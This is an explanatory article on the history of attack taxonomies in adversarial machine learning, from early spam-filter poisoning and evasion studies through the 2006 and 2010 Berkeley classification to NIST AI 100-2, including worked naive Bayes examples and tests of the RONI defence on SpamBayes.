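# Attack taxonomies in adversarial machine learning, from causative and exploratory attacks to NIST AI 100-2

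## What is an attack on a learning system, and why sort attacks into classes?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit how systems learn from data, and of defences against them. Much of the early research dealt with spam filters and network intrusion detectors. The field now also covers image classifiers, chatbots and software agents. In 2006 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a general scheme for classifying these attacks by whether the attacker influences training, what kind of failure results and how specific the target is. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) later built on that work in a series of reports now numbered AI 100-2.

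The March 2025 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) limits the field to attacks that exploit "the statistical, data-based nature of ML systems". It leaves ordinary computer break-ins, such as stealing the password to the server on which a model runs, to the older classifications of cybersecurity.

### How a spam filter learns from mail

In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham argued that spammers could get round every other barrier but still had to deliver their message, so software that recognised the message would stop them. Willison (2002), in *A plan for spam*, relayed that Graham's filter let through 5 spams in every 1,000 in tests and blocked no legitimate mail.

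Such a filter first turns each message into features, measurable properties such as whether the word "cheap" occurs in it. Wittel and Wu's *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* describes the usual model as a "bag of words", in which the software ignores word order and records which words are present or how often each occurs. During training, the user supplies example messages labeled "spam" or "ham" (legitimate mail), and the software counts how often each word appears under each label. During deployment, messages arrive without labels, and the software combines these counts into a single score for each message. In *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (Guillion and Graham-Cumming, 2006), the score runs from 0 (certainly legitimate) to 1 (certainly spam).

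The standard way of combining the counts, naive Bayes, treats each word as separate evidence. It starts from the odds that any message is spam and multiplies them by one ratio per word: how often the word occurs in spam, divided by how often it occurs in ham. In logarithms the product becomes a sum:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam}\mid x)}{P(\text{ham}\mid x)}=\log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{ham})}+\sum_i\log\frac{P(x_i\mid \text{spam})}{P(x_i\mid \text{ham})}$$

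Here *x* is the message and *x<sub>i</sub>* is its *i*-th feature. Suppose, with invented numbers, that spam and ham are equally common and that a message contains two words that are each 20 times more common in spam. The odds are then 400 to 1 that it is spam. If the spammer adds four words that are each five times more common in ham, the odds are divided by 625, and the message comes out as more likely ham than spam, although it still contains the whole sales pitch. The programmer John Graham-Cumming (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, attributed the weakness to naivety in this sense, because a "hammy" word helps a message wherever it appears.

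Security researchers treat malicious inputs as the "positive" class, so a legitimate message that lands in the junk folder is a false positive, and a spam message that reaches the inbox is a false negative.

Naive Bayes learns by counting, but many other methods search for the rule with the lowest average error on the training data. The Berkeley group, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, state the general problem in a form equivalent to this one:

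$$f^*=\arg\min_{f\in F}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

*F* is the set of rules the designer will consider, *N* is the number of training messages, *y<sub>i</sub>* is the label of message *x<sub>i</sub>*, and ℓ is the loss, which is zero for a right answer and normally positive for a wrong one. Designers often add a penalty for complicated rules so that the filter does not simply memorise its examples.

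A spam filter also has to work on new mail. Low error on old messages indicates low error on new ones only if both come from the same distribution, that is, if the same sorts of message keep arriving in the same proportions. Researchers call this the stationarity assumption, and an attacker can break it at deployment or in training. At deployment, a spammer can reword messages, as in the example above, so that new spam no longer resembles the spam in the training set. This leaves the filter itself unchanged. In training, a spammer can send, for example, spam padded with ordinary office vocabulary, expecting the user to label it and feed it back to the filter. After retraining, the filter treats those words as signs of spam and starts to remove real office mail.

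Email also changes for innocent reasons, and methods exist for tracking that kind of drift. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) argue in *Adversarial Classification* that these methods are not enough against spammers, because they do not allow the change to depend on the classifier. Spammers change their wording because of the filter, and will change it again when the filter changes.

Barreno and colleagues reserve "attack" for actions directed at the learner and use "intrusion" for actions against the computer system that the learner protects. Under this usage, a crude advertisement for watches is just spam, but it becomes part of an attack when its author chooses the words to exploit what the filter has learned.

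### Threat models and security goals

An attack that is easy for one opponent may be impossible for another, so the claim that a filter is secure means little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. For a spam filter, the threat model would cover whether the spammer knows the algorithm, can see or add to the training mail, and can find out which messages arrived, as well as who labels the training mail. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) assume that the attacker knows the training algorithm and often something about the training data. They would rather overestimate the attacker than underestimate them, which is common practice in computer security.

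With an explicit model of the attacker, a designer can at least simulate some attacks before releasing the system. A designer who only responds to the most recent attack cannot prevent the next one. *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli's 2018 history of the field, gives an example from spam filtering. In 2005, spammers began to put their text inside images. Filter makers responded with software that extracts text from pictures, spammers obscured the pictures with random noise, and filter makers moved on to other visual cues.

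An attacker's aim is usually described as damage to one of three security goals. Confidentiality means keeping information from people who should not have it, integrity means keeping information and systems from improper alteration, and availability means keeping a service usable. The grouping predates its use in machine learning, and *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents* (Howard and Longstaff, 1998) already treats versions of it as familiar. For a spam filter, Barreno and colleagues tied integrity to false negatives, which let hostile mail in, and availability mostly to false positives, which block wanted mail. NIST's reports define both terms more broadly. They also use "privacy" instead of "confidentiality", the usual term in computer security, and apply it to secrets about the model as well as to its training data. An attacker who worked out from a filter's behaviour which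 words are common in a company's private mail would breach privacy without causing the filter to misclassify any messages.

A spam filter is what NIST calls predictive AI, which outputs a label or a number. Generative AI produces text, images or other content. The difference matters for classifying attacks because a message has a true label to count errors against, while a chatbot's reply has no single correct value. Early researchers could naturally count false positives and false negatives, but these measures do not carry over easily to generative AI.

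### Attacks on spam filters before 2006

By January 2003, Graham-Cumming (2003), who worked on a Bayesian mail filter called POPFile, had collected spammers' tricks under names like "Invisible Ink" and "Slice and Dice". Many of them hid text or split words to interfere with how software reads a message, rather than with the statistics it uses. In *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) saw only two ways to get past a Bayesian filter: adding good words or using fewer bad ones. Spammers were trying both, but his own filtering rate was still above 99.7%.

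Graham had also argued, in December 2002, that spammers could not find the right good words, because the most innocent words in anyone's mail are the names of friends and terms from their work, which a stranger has no way of knowing. Graham-Cumming tested this and presented the results at a conference at MIT in 2004, then summarised them in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006). When he padded a short spam with random words, only 0.04% of the messages got through. He then sent 10,000 padded spams to a single user, each with a web bug, a remote image that notifies the sender when someone opens the message. Whenever a web bug showed that a message had been opened, he trained a second Bayesian filter on the random words in that message. The second filter thus modelled the first one's mistakes, and he used it to find a small set of words that could get a spam past the first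 filter.

The attack takes ten thousand messages per victim, a lot of effort for the result, and fails if the mail program does not load remote images. An easier version appeared within weeks. In a mailing-list exchange that February, the programmer Skip Montanaro suggested harvesting words from the target's own web pages and posts. Graham-Cumming replied that he had tried this and that it worked less well but was practical. He reported that around 40% of the uncommon words he found near his own address online were "pure ham", which suggests that a stranger could learn a good deal about a target's filter from public text.

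Wittel and Wu, also in 2004, took one short spam and produced 1,000 variants of it for each number of added words they tested. With 100 common English words added, the filter SpamBayes classed 943 variants as legitimate and the other 57 as unsure. With 100 words drawn from a dictionary, it classed none as legitimate but only 22 as spam. Another filter, CRM114, caught every variant in both tests. Critics objected that the test messages had very little header information, on which most Bayesian filters rely heavily, and Wittel and Wu wanted a larger trial. Still, the attack's success seems to have depended a good deal on the filter.

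All these tricks leave the filter unchanged. In a 2004 technical report from Dalhousie University, Henry Stern, Justin Mason and Michael Shepherd attacked its training data by putting common English words into spam that the filter would train on. The filter's precision, the share of messages classed as spam that really are spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. Kearns and Li had already proved in 1993 that an attacker who controls a fraction β of the training data can in general prevent a learner from reliably getting its error down to ε once β ≥ ε/(1 + ε). For an error of 10%, this threshold is about 9% of the data.

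Graham-Cumming added an odder attack in February 2006. His test filter retrained itself on every message, using its own classifications as labels. He sent it spams whose body was a single made-up eight-letter word. Each one raised the filter's count of spam messages, which lowered the spam probability of every genuine spam word. After 341,700 of them, the filter's catch rate for real spam had dropped from 99.80% to about 97%, and 101 of 3,417 spams got through. He concluded from the whole literature that poisoning is "real, but either impractical or defeatable".

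Dalvi and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game between two players, Classifier and Adversary, each with payoffs. Adversary can change the features of a spam, but each change reduces its payoff, and it gains only if the spam gets through. In the simplest version, a delivered spam earns 20 points and each added word loses one, so the spammer adds at most 20 words. The spammer's best move is the set of changes that brings the log-odds below the filter's threshold for the fewest points. The filter's best reply can also be calculated. For each incoming message, the new filter computes which original spams an optimal spammer would have turned into that message, and counts their probability towards a verdict of spam.

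The test used 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spams. With the mildest penalty tested for blocking legitimate mail, an ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 spams before any attack and all 481 after Adversary added words. The adversary-aware filter missed 93 when Adversary added words. When Adversary replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 spams and the adversary-aware filter missed 164.

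The recovery from 481 to 93 rests on strong assumptions. Each side knows the other's costs and payoffs, the spammer knows the original filter's learned probabilities, and nobody has tampered with the training data. The spammer also believes the original filter is still in use, and the new filter is designed for a spammer who plays optimally on that mistaken belief. So 93 is the score against a spammer who behaves exactly as the model assumes. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and gave algorithms that let an attacker learn enough about a linear filter (one that adds up weighted features) to get past it.

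### What a classification is for

In the debate over spam, researchers and vendors used "poisoning" to mean both padding a message that the filter was about to judge and corrupting the data from which the filter would learn. The word now means only tampering with training data, or with the model itself, before deployment. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold non-Bayesian filters, said that poisoning worked, while Process Software, which sold a Bayesian one, said that it had little effect. Graham-Cumming noted that each company's opinion matched its product, but the companies may also have had different attacks in mind.

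He proposed some distinctions. Active attacks, unlike passive ones, give the spammer feedback. "Type I" attacks get spam delivered, while "type II" attacks cause false positives by making innocent words look suspicious in the filter's database. Type II combines a result, blocked legitimate mail, with a method, corrupting the training data. The scheme therefore has no separate class for his one-word attack, which corrupts training data to get spam delivered. Wittel and Wu sorted tricks by technique and conceded that some did not quite fit.

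A taxonomy, meaning a set of classes with stated relations between them, can do better if it separates such properties and then combines them. A combination with no known example is then a candidate for testing. Classes also let readers compare claims about defences. For example, blocking remote images defeats an attack that needs feedback, but not the one from Dalhousie. Classes also help people recognise a result they have seen before. When the Berkeley group published a training-data attack on SpamBayes in 2008, Mason (2008), in the mailing-list post *interesting paper*, had to point out that the work closely resembled the 2004 report, which he had co-authored. He added that he had not seen spammers use such attacks.

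Howard and Longstaff, writing about computer security in general, list six tests of a good taxonomy. Its classes should not overlap, should together cover every case, and should be clear enough that classification is not uncertain. Repeated use should give the same result, whoever does the sorting. People in the field should find the scheme natural enough to accept, and it should yield some insight. Plain lists of attack names tend to fail the first test, because a virus may contain a logic bomb and so belong under two headings, and real attackers combine methods. Howard and Longstaff did not expect any scheme to pass every test, since a taxonomy only approximates its subject. Vassilev and colleagues likewise offer NIST's taxonomy as a starting point, not an exhaustive catalogue.

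The main classifications in this line appeared as follows:

- **2006:** Barreno and colleagues publish the first version of the Berkeley taxonomy.
- **2010:** Barreno and colleagues extend it and use it to sort the existing literature.
- **October 2019:** Tabassi, Burns and colleagues (2019), in *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*, present a draft from NIST and the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation.
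- **March 2023:** Oprea and Vassilev (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, put a new NIST draft out for public comment.
- **January 2024:** NIST publishes the first finished edition of AI 100-2.
- **March 2025:** Vassilev and colleagues publish the revised edition.

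## How did the first taxonomy, of 2006 and 2010, divide attacks?

The Berkeley taxonomy places every attack on three axes, each with two values, which gives eight classes. Barreno and colleagues introduced the axes in a 2006 paper, using the example of a network intrusion detector, which is software that labels traffic as normal or as an intrusion. By 2010, they had revised two of the definitions, moved the examples to spam filtering, used the classes to sort attacks published by other researchers, and added a description of attacks as a formal game between an attacker and a defender. Barreno's 2008 doctoral thesis, *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, had already set out most of this new material, still with intrusion detection as the example.

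### The three axes

The influence axis concerns what the attacker can do. In a causative attack, the attacker influences learning by controlling training data. In an exploratory attack, as defined in 2010, the attacker does not alter training but sends the trained classifier inputs chosen to exploit its mistakes, sometimes observing how it labels them. The 2006 definition of "exploratory" instead covered techniques for discovering information about the learner, such as sending it test inputs or analysing it offline. A spammer who had worked out a filter's rules but sent nothing yet would have carried out an exploratory attack under the 2006 definition but not the 2010 one.

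Barreno considers causative attacks "more fundamentally learning attacks". Many kinds of software perform badly on cleverly altered inputs, but only software that learns from data can be misled into forming a wrong model.

The security-violation axis sorts attacks by the harm they cause. Barreno and colleagues give a classifier two security goals: to keep attackers from reaching whatever the system protects (integrity) and to keep them from interfering with normal operation (availability). An integrity attack works through false negatives. A virus author, for example, wants the virus to pass as harmless. An availability attack denies service, usually through false positives. A dishonest merchant may want a filter to block shoppers on their way to a competitor's website.

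Availability also had a broader meaning in 2006, covering any attack that caused so many false positives and false negatives that the system became effectively unusable. If an attacker gets so much spam past a filter that its owner switches it off, this could be a failure of availability under the 2006 wording, but it looks more like a failure of integrity under the 2010 wording.

The specificity axis describes how narrow the attacker's intention is. A targeted attack focuses on a particular input, such as one email that the attacker wants blocked. An indiscriminate attack covers a broad class of inputs, and the attacker is satisfied with success on any of them.

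Barreno and colleagues treat the axes as independent, so an attack's place on one does not determine its place on the others. Graham-Cumming's one-word attack, which had no separate class in his own scheme, therefore has one here. It is causative because it works through training, it violates integrity because it gets spam delivered, and it is indiscriminate because it helps spam in general.

### The eight classes, with spam examples

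Barreno and colleagues illustrate the classes with four imaginary attacks on a spam filter, each in a targeted and an indiscriminate version.

| Influence | Specificity | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causative | Targeted | *The spam foretold*: train the filter to accept one particular spam | *The rogue filter*: train the filter to block a certain message |
| Causative | Indiscriminate | *The spam foretold*: train the filter to accept any one of several spams | *The rogue filter*: train the filter to block normal email broadly |
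| Exploratory | Targeted | *The shifty spammer*: disguise a chosen spam | *The unwanted reply*: flood one person's inbox |
| Exploratory | Indiscriminate | *The shifty spammer*: disguise any spam that will get through | *The unwanted reply*: flood any of several inboxes |

In a rogue filter attack, the attacker pads spam with ordinary words so that the filter, once retrained, blocks real mail. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues built working attacks of this kind in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*.

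The shifty spammer changes message headers or swaps common spam words for less common synonyms. These changes may make the message less effective at selling things, which limits how much the spammer will alter it. In the indiscriminate version, the spammer alters several campaigns to see which get through, but the number of test messages may look unusual.

In the unwanted reply, the attacker sends out a large spam campaign with the victim's address in the "From" line. The victim receives the bounced messages, automatic vacation replies and angry answers, and can no longer find real mail among them. This example fits the scheme badly because the replies are not spam, so the attack succeeds even if the filter labels every one correctly. The attacker also doesn't exploit anything the filter has learned, although in 2006 the group had reserved the word "attack" for actions against the learner.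 Barreno had used a better example for the same class, in which an attacker forges intrusions that seem to come from an innocent machine, and a detector that has learned to recognise intrusions blocks that machine.

The 2006 table's only entry for exploratory availability attacks is finding a set of points that the learner misclassifies. In 2010, Barreno and colleagues reported that such attacks on the learning components of systems were uncommon. They suspected that an attacker who wants to deny service but has no control over training has easier ways to do it. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) still describes these attacks as "not currently considered to be of interest".

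The 2010 paper did suggest one that would exploit the classifier itself. Some filters need a lot of computing time to process images, so an attacker could delay everyone's mail by sending many emails with images. *FRAME* (2025), a method for assessing the risks of attacks on machine learning, lists similar "resource-latency attacks", in which the attacker crafts inputs that slow a model down or make it more expensive to run.

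### A sales pitch with its words rearranged

Barreno and colleagues illustrate the spam foretold with a spammer who wants to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" The same words can make the harmless message "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The harmless version contains "you" twice, but a filter such as SpamBayes, as Barreno describes it, counts how many messages contain a word, not how often the word occurs in each. It therefore represents both messages as the same set of nine words.

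Suppose a naive Bayes filter has trained on 1,000 spams and 1,000 legitimate messages (the numbers are invented). The words "watch", "buy" and "really" each occur in 60 of the spams and 20 of the legitimate messages. The other six words in the pitch each occur in 300 messages of each kind. Each of the three sales words therefore triples the odds of spam, and the other six leave the odds unchanged, so the filter calculates odds of 27 to 1 that the pitch is spam.

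The spammer now sends 50 messages containing the harmless sentence, and the user files them as legitimate. After retraining, each sales word occurs in 70 of 1,050 legitimate messages, or 6.7%, compared with 6% of spams. Each of the other words occurs in 350 of 1,050, or 33.3%, compared with 30% of spams. All nine ratios are now 0.9. Together with the slightly larger share of legitimate mail, they give

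$$\frac{1000}{1050}\times 0.9^9\approx 0.37$$

or odds of about 2.7 to 1 that the pitch is legitimate. The spammer sends the original pitch without changing a word, and the filter delivers it.

The attack is causative because the spammer prepared it by influencing the training data, and it violates integrity because the error is a false negative. The attack is targeted if the spammer set out to send this particular pitch, but indiscriminate if any of a large number of variants would have been acceptable, in which case the spammer needs the filter to accept only one of them.

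Barreno and colleagues see the main limitation as timing, since the filter has to retrain on the harmless messages before the campaign begins. Labels are another obstacle, because the filter can't distinguish the two sentences and so, before the attack, would also have rated the harmless one 27 to 1 likely to be spam. If it had trained on its own classifications, it would then have rated the pitch even more likely to be spam. The spammer therefore needs a user who moves the messages out of the junk folder, or enough additional innocent words to get them past the filter. The 2010 paper assumes that the learner can obtain true labels, for example from people who sort the training set by hand, and careful sorting helps the spammer here because the messages really are harmless.

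Some pitches are also harder to prepare for, because a word like "Viagra" is such a strong sign of spam that the filter may be difficult to retrain. A filter that recorded pairs of adjacent words would not confuse the two sentences, because the only pair they share is "do you". Barreno and colleagues leave open whether the benefits of more complex models generally outweigh their drawbacks, such as needing more training data.

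### The exploratory and causative games

The games turn these descriptions into a sequence of choices. The defender chooses a learning procedure *H*, which takes a set of training messages and produces a classifier *f*. The attacker chooses a procedure for generating some or all of the data. In the formal version, the players choose only these procedures, not individual messages, and the cost depends on the result of running both.

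In the exploratory game, the steps are as follows:

1. The defender chooses *H*.
2. The attacker chooses a procedure *A<sub>E</sub>* for producing the messages that the classifier will face after training.
3. A training set *X* comes from a fixed distribution *P<sub>T</sub>*, which the attacker does not control.
4. Training produces the classifier *f* = *H*(*X*).
5. The attacker's procedure produces a new distribution, *P<sub>E</sub>* = *A<sub>E</sub>*(*X*, *f*), and a set of evaluation messages *E* comes from it.
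6. The classifier labels the messages in *E*, and the players add up the cost.

The causative game gives the attacker a further choice:

1. The defender chooses *H*.
2. The attacker chooses *A<sub>E</sub>* and also a procedure *A<sub>T</sub>* for influencing the training data.
3. *A<sub>T</sub>* determines the training distribution *P<sub>T</sub>*, and the training set *X* comes from it.
4. Training, evaluation and the adding up of costs proceed as in the exploratory game.

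In both games the total cost is

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in E} C(x,f(x),y)$$

where *C* is the defender's cost when the classifier gives message *x* the label *f*(*x*) and the true label is *y*. The labels are 1 for malicious and 0 for benign.

In the watch example, *H* is naive Bayes, *A<sub>T</sub>* adds the 50 harmless messages to the training data, and *A<sub>E</sub>* sends the pitch. The cost arises in the last step, when the filter labels the pitch 0, though its true label is 1.

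Influence determines which moves the attacker has and when they take effect. In both games, the defender chooses *H* first. In the exploratory game, training ends before the attacker's data arrive, so the attacker can only look for weaknesses that *f* already has. In the causative game, the attacker's data help produce *f*, so the attacker can create weaknesses and use them later.

The other two axes change *C* but not the order of moves. An integrity attack puts high costs on false negatives, while an availability attack puts them on false positives. A targeted attack concentrates the cost on a few messages, while an indiscriminate one spreads it over many. Suppose a filter lets through three spam messages and blocks two legitimate ones, including a job offer. If each relevant error costs one point, the total is three for an indiscriminate integrity attack, two for an indiscriminate availability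 attack, and one for a targeted attack meant to block the job offer.

*A Framework for Secure Learning* (2019), a book chapter that builds on the Berkeley papers, keeps this link between the axes and the game.

Barreno generally assumes that the defender's loss equals the attacker's gain, but concedes that the two rarely match so neatly in practice. For example, a spammer who garbles a message to get it delivered may sell less but annoy the recipient as much as before. An earlier game by Dalvi and colleagues handled this more directly, by reducing the spammer's payoff for every change to a message. However, the spammer in that game responded only to the original filter, while in the Berkeley game *A<sub>E</sub>* may depend on the actual classifier *f*.

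The attacker's knowledge of *X* and *f* varies with the setting. In the worst case for the defender, the attacker knows both completely. An attacker who knows less may be able to learn more by probing, which Barreno and colleagues define as submitting inputs to the classifier and using the labels it returns. A message such as "Request denied" may be enough to reveal a label.

The 2006 paper roughly estimates how many probes this takes. If the attacker doesn't know the form of the classifier's rule, the number could be proportional to the number of possible inputs, which is more than a million for a filter that checks for just 20 words. If the attacker knows the learning algorithm, a few well-chosen probes could be enough. An attacker with a copy of a widely distributed classifier can test inputs on it privately and send the victim only those that pass. The taxonomy treats probing as a technique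 and gives it no class of its own. An attacker who already knows enough about the training data and the algorithm can carry out an exploratory attack without probing.

Both games can be repeated, with each player knowing everything that happened in earlier rounds. The 2006 paper doesn't define a general game, but it analyzes one repeated causative attack exactly. The victim is a simple anomaly detector that draws a sphere of fixed radius around the average of its training data and treats everything inside as normal. It retrains regularly on the data it has accepted. The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular intrusion that lies outside the sphere, and so places new points at the sphere's edge, on the side nearest the intrusion. The detector accepts them, the average moves, and after enough rounds the sphere covers the intrusion. Barreno and colleagues call this a causative, targeted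 integrity attack.

A single round can move the sphere only a limited distance, however many points the attacker uses. Over many rounds there is no limit, but points from earlier rounds stay in the training set and make the average harder to shift. If the detector starts with *N* legitimate points and the sphere has to move by *D* times its radius, the attacker needs at least

$$M \geq N\,(e^{D}-1)$$

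points. With 1,000 legitimate points, moving the sphere by one radius takes about 1,700 attack points and moving it by three takes about 19,100. The formula assumes that no further legitimate data arrive once the attack has begun, which favours the attacker. The label "causative targeted integrity" conveys none of this. It identifies the attacker's route and aim, but the difficulty depends on the algorithm and on how it retrains.

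### Problems with the classes

Barreno and colleagues acknowledge that every axis, and specificity in particular, is a spectrum. A spammer with one pitch is at the targeted end, and one who would accept any of several thousand is at the indiscriminate end. A spammer with five is harder to classify, because the 2006 definition counts "a small set of points" as targeted without limiting the set's size. Two people could easily classify the same attack differently, and Howard and Longstaff had listed consistent results among their tests of a good taxonomy.

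The type of target also varies between classes. The "spam foretold" attack targets a message, while the "unwanted reply" attack targets an inbox because, as Barreno and colleagues point out, a flood of mail necessarily affects everything in it. The 2006 table describes a targeted causative availability attack as making the system unusable for one person or service.

The line between causative and exploratory attacks is sharper and depends on whether the attack affects training data. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) says that a causative attack may affect training data alone or both training and test data, whereas an exploratory attack affects only test data. A spammer who corrupts the training set and then rewords the final spam is therefore in the same class as one who corrupts the training set but sends the spam unchanged. An attacker's control over training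 can range from complete control over some fraction of the data to a slight bias in how someone collects them.

A more serious restriction is that the 2010 paper considers only classifiers that separate malicious inputs from benign ones, and leaves the rest to future work. SpamBayes has a third label, "unsure", which Barreno and colleagues group with legitimate mail because the user will see both. This works well enough for email, but a program that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and horses has no malicious class. If an attacker makes it label a cat as a dog, the error is neither a false positive nor a false negative, so the 2010 definitions do not determine whether the attack violated integrity or availability.

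The definitions are easy to reverse, even for a two-class filter. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) presents the three axes but describes an integrity attack as one that seeks false positives, the opposite of the Berkeley definition. The two would agree only if "positive" meant "accepted as legitimate". *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* avoids the problem by defining violations in terms of access. In an integrity violation the attacker gains access to whatever the classifier protects, and in an availability violation legitimate users lose access.

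The axis also classifies attacks by the immediate error they cause, not by the attacker's final purpose. Barreno and colleagues describe a spammer who gets a filter to block so much legitimate mail that the user turns it off and then sees the advertisements. This counts as an attack on availability, even though the spammer has the same goal as other spammers.

The axes don't cover what the attacker knows. Both papers assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, and an attack that also requires the complete training set falls into the same class as one that requires almost none of it. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, a study of attacks on a common type of classifier, assumes that the attacker knows both the algorithm and the training data. It describes knowledge of the training data as generally unrealistic and suggests that a real attacker could use a substitute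 set from the same source. For someone deciding which attacks to worry about, whether the attacker needs the actual training data or only a substitute may matter more than whether the attack is targeted or indiscriminate.

The scheme has no class for stealing data, although Barreno and colleagues noted in 2006 that an attacker who knew a classifier's exact decision boundary might be able to infer confidential information about its training set. Barreno gives the example of a hospital's spam filter, which may contain sensitive medical information because it was trained on the medical staff's email.

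Because such a theft need not involve any misclassification, the formal game's cost function can assign it zero. The 2010 definition of "exploratory" made this omission worse by requiring that an attack exploit misclassifications, since the 2006 definition had also covered discovering information. The 2010 paper leaves the measurement of leaked information as an open problem, noting that exposing nine digits of someone's social security number is far more damaging than exposing nine digits of their postal code. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) added privacy as a third kind of security violation.

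## Did those classes help researchers find attacks and test defences?

Barreno and colleagues used the taxonomy to sort published attacks and to choose new ones to try. Most known attacks on spam filters at the time were exploratory integrity attacks, in which spammers disguise a message to get it into the inbox. Barreno's thesis describes using the taxonomy to look for kinds of attack that had received less attention. The group chose causative availability attacks, which corrupt the training data so that the filter blocks legitimate mail. They tried these on SpamBayes, an open-source filter with more than 700,000 downloads.

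### Attacks on SpamBayes through its training mail

SpamBayes gives each word a score from 0 (a sign of legitimate mail) to 1 (a sign of spam). Nelson and colleagues give the raw score of a word *w* as

$$\frac{s_w}{s_w+h_w}$$

where *s<sub>w</sub>* is the share of spam messages in the training set that contain the word, and *h<sub>w</sub>* is the share of legitimate messages that do. The filter then moves each score towards a default value, with the largest adjustments for words it has rarely seen. To judge a new message, it takes up to 150 words with the most extreme scores, ignores any between 0.4 and 0.6, and combines the rest into a message score. By default, a message scoring up to 0.15 is legitimate, one above 0.9 is spam, and anything in between is "unsure".

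Nelson and colleagues assume that the attacker can get messages into the training set and write anything in the body, but has little control over the headers. They also assume that the filter always learns from these messages as spam. A user who labels mail by hand would give them the same label, since they are spam.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the training set contains 5,000 spams and 5,000 legitimate messages, and that the word "invoice" occurs in 10 of the spams and 200 of the legitimate messages. Its raw score is 0.05. If an attacker adds 101 spams that contain the word, its score rises to 0.35. If those spams also contain a surname that had occurred in 10 legitimate messages and no spams, the surname's score rises from 0 to 0.91. Rare words are thus the easiest to corrupt, but Huang and colleagues point out that they are also less likely to appear in later mail.

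The dictionary attack is indiscriminate. Adding a word to an attack message doesn't change any other word's score, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message that contains it. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should therefore include every possible word. That is impractical, so Nelson and colleagues used a 98,568-word English dictionary and, as an alternative, the 90,000 most common words in a collection of posts from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups.

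They tested the attack on samples from a public collection of 92,189 emails, most of them spam, built around mail from the energy company Enron. With 10,000 training messages, half of them spam, 101 attack messages containing the Usenet words made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The English dictionary did less damage because it lacks the slang and misspellings that people use in email.

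The attacker in this test controlled only about 1% of the messages but a much larger share of the words. The 204 messages in the Usenet version of the attack contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. Mason, one of the developers who had studied a similar attack in 2004, wondered how big the messages had to be and suggested limiting how many words the filter learns from each one.

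The focused attack is targeted at one expected message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. To block it, the attacker sends spam containing words the bid is likely to include, such as the names of the competitor's products and staff. With 300 attack messages added to a 5,000-message inbox, guessing 30% of the target's words was enough to change the filter's classification of 60% of the targets. The spam scores of words the attacker failed to guess fell slightly, because the extra spam did not contain them, but the scores of the guessed words rose by more.

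Published results for smaller focused attacks differ widely. Nelson and colleagues report that 100 attack messages caused errors on 32% of targets when the attacker guessed half the words. Barreno's thesis, from the same year, reports nearly 100% for the same number of messages and share of words. The difference may be partly due to whether "unsure" counts as an error. Nelson and colleagues consider "unsure" almost as bad as "spam" for legitimate mail, because a filter that often gives that verdict saves its user little time.

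### A defence that tests each training message

Nelson and colleagues also proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which measures the effect of each new message before the filter learns from it. Barreno and colleagues describe a larger test of the method in 2010, with these steps:

1. The software trains one filter on 100 messages and a second filter on the same messages plus the new one.
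2. Both filters classify another 100 messages whose labels are known.
3. The software repeats this with two more pairs of samples and averages the change in accuracy.
4. It rejects the new message if accuracy on either spam or legitimate mail falls unusually far, meaning more than three standard deviations below the median change for a set of ordinary messages.

The table shows the share of legitimate mail that SpamBayes still labelled as legitimate. In each attack, the attacker controlled 1% of an inbox of about 1,000 messages. The figures for focused attacks count only the targeted messages.

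| Attack | Without RONI | With RONI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 95% |
| English dictionary | 66% | 95% |
| Usenet words | 47% | 95% |
| Every possible word | 4.6% | 95% |
| Focused, 10% of words guessed | 78% | 79% |
| Focused, 30% guessed | 30% | 36% |
| Focused, 50% guessed | 5.8% | 19% |
| Focused, 100% guessed | 0% | 21% |

RONI rejected every dictionary attack message, but only 7% of focused attack messages when the attacker had guessed 10% of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker had guessed all of them. Barreno and colleagues explain that a dictionary attack affects many kinds of mail, so the damage shows up in the test messages, while a focused attack affects one future message, which may not resemble any test message.

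This is the best evidence that the classes were useful for testing. Both attacks corrupt training data to block legitimate mail, and they differ only on the specificity axis. If the group had tried only the indiscriminate version, RONI would have seemed a complete success. The tests still favoured the defence, because they used the original attack messages rather than ones redesigned to get past RONI.

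RONI has other drawbacks. It rejected about 3% of ordinary messages, although the filter then caught more spam (87% instead of 80%), perhaps because training on some ordinary messages makes the filter less accurate. Training took about a hundred times as long. RONI might also reject the first examples of a new kind of spam because they differ from earlier spam. Barreno and colleagues leave open whether its benefits outweigh these drawbacks in practice, while Mason thought it might be worth adding to SpamBayes to defend against the less targeted attacks.

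A second defence did worse. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so Nelson and colleagues tried resetting the filter's two thresholds after each round of training. The filter then never labelled legitimate mail as spam, but it labelled almost all spam as "unsure", even when the attacker controlled only 1% of the inbox.

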